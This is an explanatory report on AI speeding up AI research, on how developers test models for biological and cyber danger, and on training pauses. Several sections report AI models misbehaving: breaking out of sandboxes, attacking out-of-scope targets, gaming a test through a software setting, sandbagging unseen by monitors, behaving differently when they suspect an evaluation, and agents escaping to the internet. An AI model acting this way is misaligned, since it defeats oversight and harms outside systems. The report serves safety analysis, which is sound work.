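How long each round takes matters as much as the size of the gain. Ord shows that capability can't grow without limit by a definite date unless the time per round falls rapidly towards zero. Ten rounds of four months each take more than three years. If the first round takes four months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into eight months. In practice, the time needed to train a large model limits how short a round can be, and Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability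 research adds to that time. The AI Futures Project now includes training time in its forecasting model, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

### Is the loop strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition in a form that people can try to measure:

strength = r × s × k

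Here r is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The proportional rise in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index is s, and k is the number of index points a developer gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

They estimate r at 1, because efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. Epoch's data put k at about 6.5. The strength therefore reaches 1 if s is about 0.15, which means each index point makes research about 15% more productive.

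The estimate of s comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That puts the strength a little under 0.6, well short of self-sustaining.

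The researchers stress that this conclusion is fragile. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain was twofold, the strength falls to about 0.3. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, has been rising tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate in the same formula raises r to 2.1 and the strength to about 1.2, which is above the threshold. The value of s has probably been rising too, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did. The calculation is useful mainly because it identifies which numbers matter, and companies hold most of them.

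The loop could also start strongly and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost then falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. A shortage of chips for experiments could cause one, because a lab with far more ideas would still need chips to test them.

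A second loop runs outside the lab, where better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the two loops together. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to unbounded growth within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, the step most in dispute, so it is better evidence about what would follow automation than about whether automation is near.

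### What the companies' own research shows

Most of the evidence on AI's contribution to AI research, including all the figures below, comes from companies that would benefit from appearing to be ahead.

- Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the number of lines of code that each engineer merges per day as roughly eight times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024.
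- In the same article, Anthropic compares Claude with its researchers in choosing what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 managed 50%.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.
- A chart from OpenAI, which Willison reproduces, has the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

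Several of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much they benefit from it. A researcher can spend $600 a day on agents that produce nothing useful, and writing eight times as many lines of code can yield far less than eight times as much progress. A tiny share may still be small after growing a hundredfold. The research-decision result is more informative because it concerns judgment, which sceptics expect AI to learn last.

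Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more chips or other inputs. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic found that its models had not produced such a sustained doubling.

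Anthropic had invited METR to check the claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the METR investigation, thinks Anthropic already has.

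METR's main evidence is that Anthropic's own capability index has been improving about twice as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8 times). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that they attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.8 times. In the simple loop above, a strength of about 0.45 would produce that speed-up.

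In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but overall progress only doubled. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration, and some arises because research also needs chips and time to run experiments, which faster staff do not supply. A few months earlier, the same people had reported being about 6 times as productive with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, a further doubling would put the loop's strength above 1 only if the newer model was less than about 4.5 index points better.

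METR disclosed that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to keep other developers from learning how to go faster.

Public data gave little warning. In spring 2026, Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was almost exactly on METR's trend at an 80% success rate. METR later estimated that Anthropic had already been moving faster for several months by then. Either the acceleration was too recent to show in one released model, or it affected Anthropic's index more than long tasks.

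Ramez Naam reads the results on OpenAI's research tasks as showing that useful ability is growing slowly. An agent that fails most day-long tasks needs a person to catch the failures, which limits how much of the loop it can take over. But success rates in the same results are rising, which suggests that the loop is getting stronger.

AI agents looked less capable in an experiment outside the companies. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. It then gave six AI models the already highly optimised code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents had made only small contributions. By METR's estimate, though, $10,000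 of human labour would improve the speed by only about 4%, so even agents as good as the volunteers would have made small gains.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent of this kind to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. It clears the low branches quickly and then stops being useful until someone builds a taller robot. A burst of AI-made discoveries just after a new model arrives is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change in the pace of discovery.

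### Pachocki's wave and the doubts about it

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects AI to find better ways of pretraining. Deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and he thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances could arrive as soon as 2027. The Free Press Journal reports that he compares this to mathematics, where OpenAI's models quickly went from producing few results to many. He says AI has already played a meaningful part in designing the company's latest models, though OpenAI credits most of its progress in 2026 to people and compute.

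Pachocki made a similar forecast at the release of GPT-5.5, when he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 fits that prediction, but he gave no number or date, so almost any good year would have fitted it.

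The best reply to the comparison with mathematics is that new pretraining methods are harder to check than proofs. A computer or a few experts can often verify a proof with little effort, but a developer has to train models to verify a pretraining method, and some methods only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If that continues, an AI could propose a thousand ideas in an afternoon and OpenAI would still have to choose which few to test properly. A possible answer is that researchers looked for ideas that work at large scale because they were scaling up, and that AI could find ideas that don't need large scale if compute were the constraint.

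Data could be another limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. AI can filter text and build practice problems for other models, so this need not stop AI from improving AI, but it could limit the gains to fields where a program can check the answers. Some sceptics go further and argue that nobody can become good at solving problems without access to those problems, so broad ability can come only through slow and expensive use in the world. On that view, AI research could speed up dramatically with little effect on medicine or management.

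Forecasters had not ruled out a large acceleration. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. After METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

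These views start from nearly the same point but imply very different gains over two years. At the recent trend on Epoch's index, 15 points a year, the best model would gain 30 points. If every company matched the pace that METR estimates for Anthropic and held it, the gain would be about 60 points. If the pace kept doubling each year, the gain would be about 130. By comparison, the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was 41 points. The 60-point gain requires only the feedback that Anthropic may already have, while the 130-point gain requires that feedback to keep strengthening. One doubling at one company is too little evidence to choose between them.

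## Telling benefit from danger

If the best AI model gains another 60 points on Epoch's index over the next two years, we won't be able to tell from the score whether people are better off. Much of the knowledge that helps a model design a vaccine would also help it design a disease, and its score on a test of biological skill is the same whichever it is used to design.

Software security is the clearest case, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in programs. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new Claude Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 already published flaws. The model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has used successive Claude models all year to find and fix flaws. One of its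 engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler flaws to find.

Who gains depends largely on who searches first. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a program. An attacker who gets the model first can use all 100, but if the program's makers run it first and fix 90, an attacker who gets it later has only ten left. Machines that nobody updates keep every flaw either way, so the same model could make Firefox safer and an old hospital computer less safe.

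Developers try to favour defenders by controlling access. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but its classifiers (software that checks each request) block high-risk security work and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and goes to organisations Anthropic has vetted.

These safeguards also block useful work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology. Many people who work on vaccines need virology. Anthropic can count the requests it blocks, but it can't easily tell how many came from people who meant harm.

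### Whether the risk can be steered

Dario Amodei thinks such choices largely determine how dangerous AI is. In the essay where he calls stopping infeasible, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. Whether criminals can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and on how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can inspect its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built AI can also help defend against carelessly built AI. He concludes that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

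Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He grants that a careless developer can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems apart from their economic and social effects. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build far more capable AI safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't.

They disagree more about how far good choices can reduce the risk than about whether choices matter. If careful development cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, Amodei would be right that choices affect the odds but wrong that the remaining risk was very small.

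There is good evidence that developers' choices affect how their models behave. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed computing environment). A model could solve most of the scenarios only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Developers can evidently train models to behave better in tests like this one, but the same methods may not work on a model that understands its tests better than the testers do, which is the case that worries Mowshowitz. A careful company also can't control what other companies choose to do.

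Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to steer AI mostly from outside the laboratories. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They consider both normal technologies, even though both transformed societies. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the invention of new methods, their development into products, and the spread of those products. A capability curve covers only invention. In their view, most benefit and harm come from use, which spreads slowly enough to leave time for corrections. Their main policy against catastrophe is resilience, which means strengthening whatever AI might damage.

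They also doubt that a model can reliably separate good uses from bad ones. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and the model that writes it usually has too little information to determine which. They would therefore rely more on defences such as email filters than on the model's refusals.

This position is compatible with fast progress on benchmarks. Some readers came to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor after GPT-5's disappointing launch. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the two told these readers that they might have misunderstood the view, because it doesn't depend on models failing to improve.

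The argument is weaker for attackers than for ordinary users. A hospital has to test an AI product, buy it, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while a criminal needs only an account or a downloaded model, so slow adoption would delay the defence more than the attack. For these threats, it matters a great deal whether a developer can recognise a dangerous model before releasing it.

### How developers test for danger

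Testers begin by defining a specific threat, because "is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. They specify who might cause the harm, what that person would try to do and what currently makes it hard. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers a novice who wants to make a known pathogen and, separately, an expert who wants to create a new one.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that could meaningfully help the novice is at the High level, and OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that could help the expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work alone, is at the Critical level. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

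Developers remove as many safeguards as they can when testing a model, because refusals would hide the model's capabilities and an attacker might later find a way round the safeguards. Testers switch off the classifiers and sometimes use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. They compare the model's scores with those of human experts, and then people at the company judge whether it has crossed the threshold.

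OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level in biology. OpenAI based its reference scores on the results of human experts.

| What the questions cover | OpenAI's reference score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
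| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The test of practical knowledge has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 at least in part and got six wrong. It reaches the reference score only if refusals count as successes, which is how OpenAI counts them because it wants a high estimate of the danger. On that basis Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. But all four tests use written questions, and OpenAI accepts that trials with people in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

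Astra scored below the reference score on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the Critical level, in which a model predicts the results of biological experiments. OpenAI says three of the reference scores were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a result just above or below those scores would mean little.

### What "cannot rule out" means

It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because one success is enough, while a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too soon. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, more training, different tools or longer runs might reveal more ability.

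Small samples also leave a model's true success rate uncertain. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be nearly 14%, because a model with a 13.9% success rate would fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time (0.861^20 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Developers therefore often conclude that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. They mean that the evidence of safety fell short of their standard, which can happen even if they haven't seen the ability and don't think it likely. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards that its policy required for that level of help (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025).

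OpenAI used the same words about Astra's hacking ability in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026). The company tightened security around the model's weights, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls. It did this before it knew whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and concluded 25 days later that it had.

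Under this rule, uncertainty makes the developer spend time and money instead of exposing the public to the risk. The drawback is that "cannot rule out" can describe either a model that narrowly passed many good tests or one that nobody has tested properly. Outsiders need to see the tests to tell which.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

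OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. OpenAI didn't fully trust this result, because Astra's training data could have included descriptions of those flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled another published one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

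OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a well-defended browser and operating system to attack. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of both products.

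The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened" systems, but OpenAI's own experts had described success against two. Rating Astra as Critical was a sensible precaution, but another company could have rated it High based on the same results.

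### A simulated network and a real laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how far models can get through a whole cyberattack. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and control. In March 2026 it published a comparison of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. When each attempt was limited to 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

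Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker needs only money to do the same. The best attempt completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, which would take a human expert about six hours. The institute estimated that the whole attack would take an expert 14 hours. In April it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

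No one was defending the simulated network, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence that leading models can take over a small, poorly defended network if someone first gives them a way in. They are much weaker evidence that models could take over a bank's network with a security team on duty.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled a virology project. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, so they couldn't choose a more flattering measure of success afterwards.

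In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the workflow (about four people), compared with 6.6% (about five) in the other group, a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Across the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

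The trial is evidence against the idea that models of that period turned novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show that the models gave no help, because the interval includes both a modest handicap and a large advantage. The researchers would have needed about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. The trial also doesn't show how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice.

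### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

In 2026 Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold, which it calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version described a model that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In the new version, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

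The change in wording may have affected Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it hadn't reached CB-2. That finding is consistent with the new wording but seems hard to reconcile with the old. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, which its *System Card* (2026) attributes to weaknesses that limit how far the model can replace scarce experts.

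Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to complete demanding projects with Mythos 5.2. One project involved viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. According to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

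Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have put it above. The criticism is fair, because a developer that hasn't set the threshold beforehand can find a reason why each small improvement falls short. MCNAIR's outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1 identifies another difficulty, Anthropic's heavy reliance on tests that need skilled people. Such tests are slow and expensive, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks.

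### Measuring the benefits

In fairness, claims of benefit should meet the same standard. A developer should say who benefits, compare people who have the model with people who don't, and publish the result even if the comparison shows no effect.

The evidence that the work is correct is strongest in mathematics. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that about 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the gain is a more certain proof and a quick way to check other proofs. Anthropic also says Fable finished a calculation that physicists had abandoned as too laborious, about how black holes form in very small theoretical universes. Both claims come from the developer, and few people outside these fields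 will notice a benefit soon.

In medicine, results depend heavily on what researchers measure. Astra scored 64.7 points on HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' questions, compared with 60.5 for Sol. That is a real improvement in answers, but the test involves no patients.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. The users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from several that the model suggested.

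A tool for professionals did better in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study that OpenAI helped to run, covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians whose software included an OpenAI model that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But the share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

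In a well-known 2025 study of productivity, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In a later round, developers from the first study were about 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR suspected that this result understated the gain, because some developers wouldn't take part if they might have to work without AI.

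The first result is also a reason to be careful with Anthropic's biology exercise, which relied partly on participants' own opinions of how much the model had helped. Anyone reassured by the laboratory trial with novices should be equally cautious about promises of medical advice for all, because in both studies people with a model achieved much less than the model's test scores suggested.

### Models that recognise a test

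A test of behaviour is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Models now often write in their reasoning that they may be in an evaluation, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, detected such remarks in 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum reasoning effort. It concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model either way. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

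Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and breaks the rules 4% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects half of its tests, testers will measure a violation rate of 2%. If a newer version suspects nine in ten, they will measure 0.4% and may conclude that training has made it five times safer, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

OpenAI checked for this effect by replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, the reduction was about 57%, so the tasks where a model voiced suspicion don't explain the improvement. This method would miss cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

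Awareness can also make a model look worse. The UK institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets that weren't part of the exercise. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated, which they were, and the institute doesn't yet know whether it would have attacked real ones. It isn't safe to assume that it wouldn't have, because other companies' models have gone beyond their limits in real incidents after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

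Test software can also give away answers. OpenAI retired one biology test after some versions of Astra used the name of a software setting to work out how many correct options each question had. A model can raise its score this way without knowing more biology.

### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Developers also rely on a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. Other models read it and alert staff to signs of trouble. OpenAI found that monitorability, which is how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions, fell substantially between Sol and Astra.

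Part of the reason is that Astra writes out less of its reasoning and has less need to. The UK institute gave models mathematics problems to answer without any written reasoning. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra can also control its written reasoning. It followed the institute's instructions about the form of that reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol.

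OpenAI released Astra anyway because other results were better. Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol in most tests. Monitors with access to both its actions and its reasoning detected nearly all the sabotage that OpenAI told it to attempt, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. But in tests where OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, the monitors often missed it. A model that did this without being told to could appear to be below a capability threshold it had already crossed.

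The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that some regulations also depend on being able to observe what a model does. OpenAI says it will not let monitorability fall below a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that models behave well, but it hasn't said what the limit is. In November, OpenAI wrote that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and proposed monitorability as the main test for whether developers may pass the first of a series of shared thresholds. Until monitoring improves, good test results for a more capable model will deserve less confidence than the same results did for a weaker one.

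### What developers learn at each stage

Before training, a developer can write down the threats it fears and decide which results would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the thresholds, but it couldn't know which model would cross one. It announced that Astra might be Critical after only a few days of striking test results. By then, employees were already using the model. A developer therefore has to secure a training run before it knows how dangerous the resulting model will be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its analysis the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

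Before release, a developer can establish that a model has certain dangerous abilities and can try known attacks on its safeguards, but can't try attacks that nobody has invented yet. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and closes the accounts of people who keep trying.

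Some harms become visible only when people use a model. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. OpenAI warns that a user can spread a harmful project over several conversations, accounts and products, with each request looking harmless by itself. A test that scores single answers would miss the project, and a monitor at any one company would also miss it if the user divided the work among several companies.

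Benefits take even longer to establish, because someone has to follow patients or count finished work. By the time Hong and colleagues reported their trial with novices, the leading developers had released stronger models than the ones in the trial. A developer can learn sooner by widening access in stages. OpenAI is giving access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first and then to more defenders, so that it can correct mistakes while few people have access. A developer loses this option once it publishes a model's weights.

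## How one developer can stop, and when developers have

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can stop work on the model at any stage, from before pretraining to long after release, without anyone's permission. In the prospectus for its November 2026 initial public offering, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It said it couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would recognise every capability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

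Few people could overrule those calls. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. A separate trust elects most of the board, but the founders and employees together can override it. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't force faster launches or a longer pause.

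### Delaying or interrupting training

It is simplest for a developer to stop before pretraining begins. Anthropic did this when it postponed the start of its next run from November to January, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes the delay as a pause in training.

Much of Anthropic's other work continued, including selling its models, and it released new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. It moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment (making models behave as people intend), and began setting up computing systems that would make its models' weights harder to steal, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security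 issues in its internal systems.

In a delay like this, the company mainly loses time, because it can use the chips for other work. At the recent pace on Epoch's capability index, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, or about 3.5 at the doubled pace that METR found inside Anthropic. By comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are 17 points apart. These figures probably overstate the loss, because they assume all progress stopped for six weeks, but Anthropic was still improving the models it already had.

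Interrupting reinforcement learning is also technically easy. Training software regularly saves copies of the weights, so a developer can stop a run and later continue from the last copy.

OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It said in August that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also cited the rapid progress of its own research and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

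OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that smaller runs continued in the meantime so that OpenAI could test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

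OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes but gave no figure, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but it leaves out the engineers' time and the delay to its models.

The pause in September, after a research model reached the internet, was shorter but also covered evaluation and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, and some escaped and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and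 improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but barred internet access for frontier training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original breach to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing. That date is probably a misprint, because Press Trust of India dated the breach to 20 September, the day the pause began.

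### Suspending tests and restricting internal use

A developer can also stop testing a model. During security tests, Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computer systems because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. In response, the company suspended some cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused reinforcement learning in its higher-risk practice environments, according to NDTV. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) put the training pause at several weeks.

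Suspending a test removes the risk of running it, but the developer then learns less about its model. If the developer keeps training the model while hacking tests are suspended, the model could cross a capability threshold without anyone measuring it. The developer can avoid this by also holding back training or release, or by moving the tests to a more secure system. Anthropic suspended only some of its tests, so it could still learn something from the rest.

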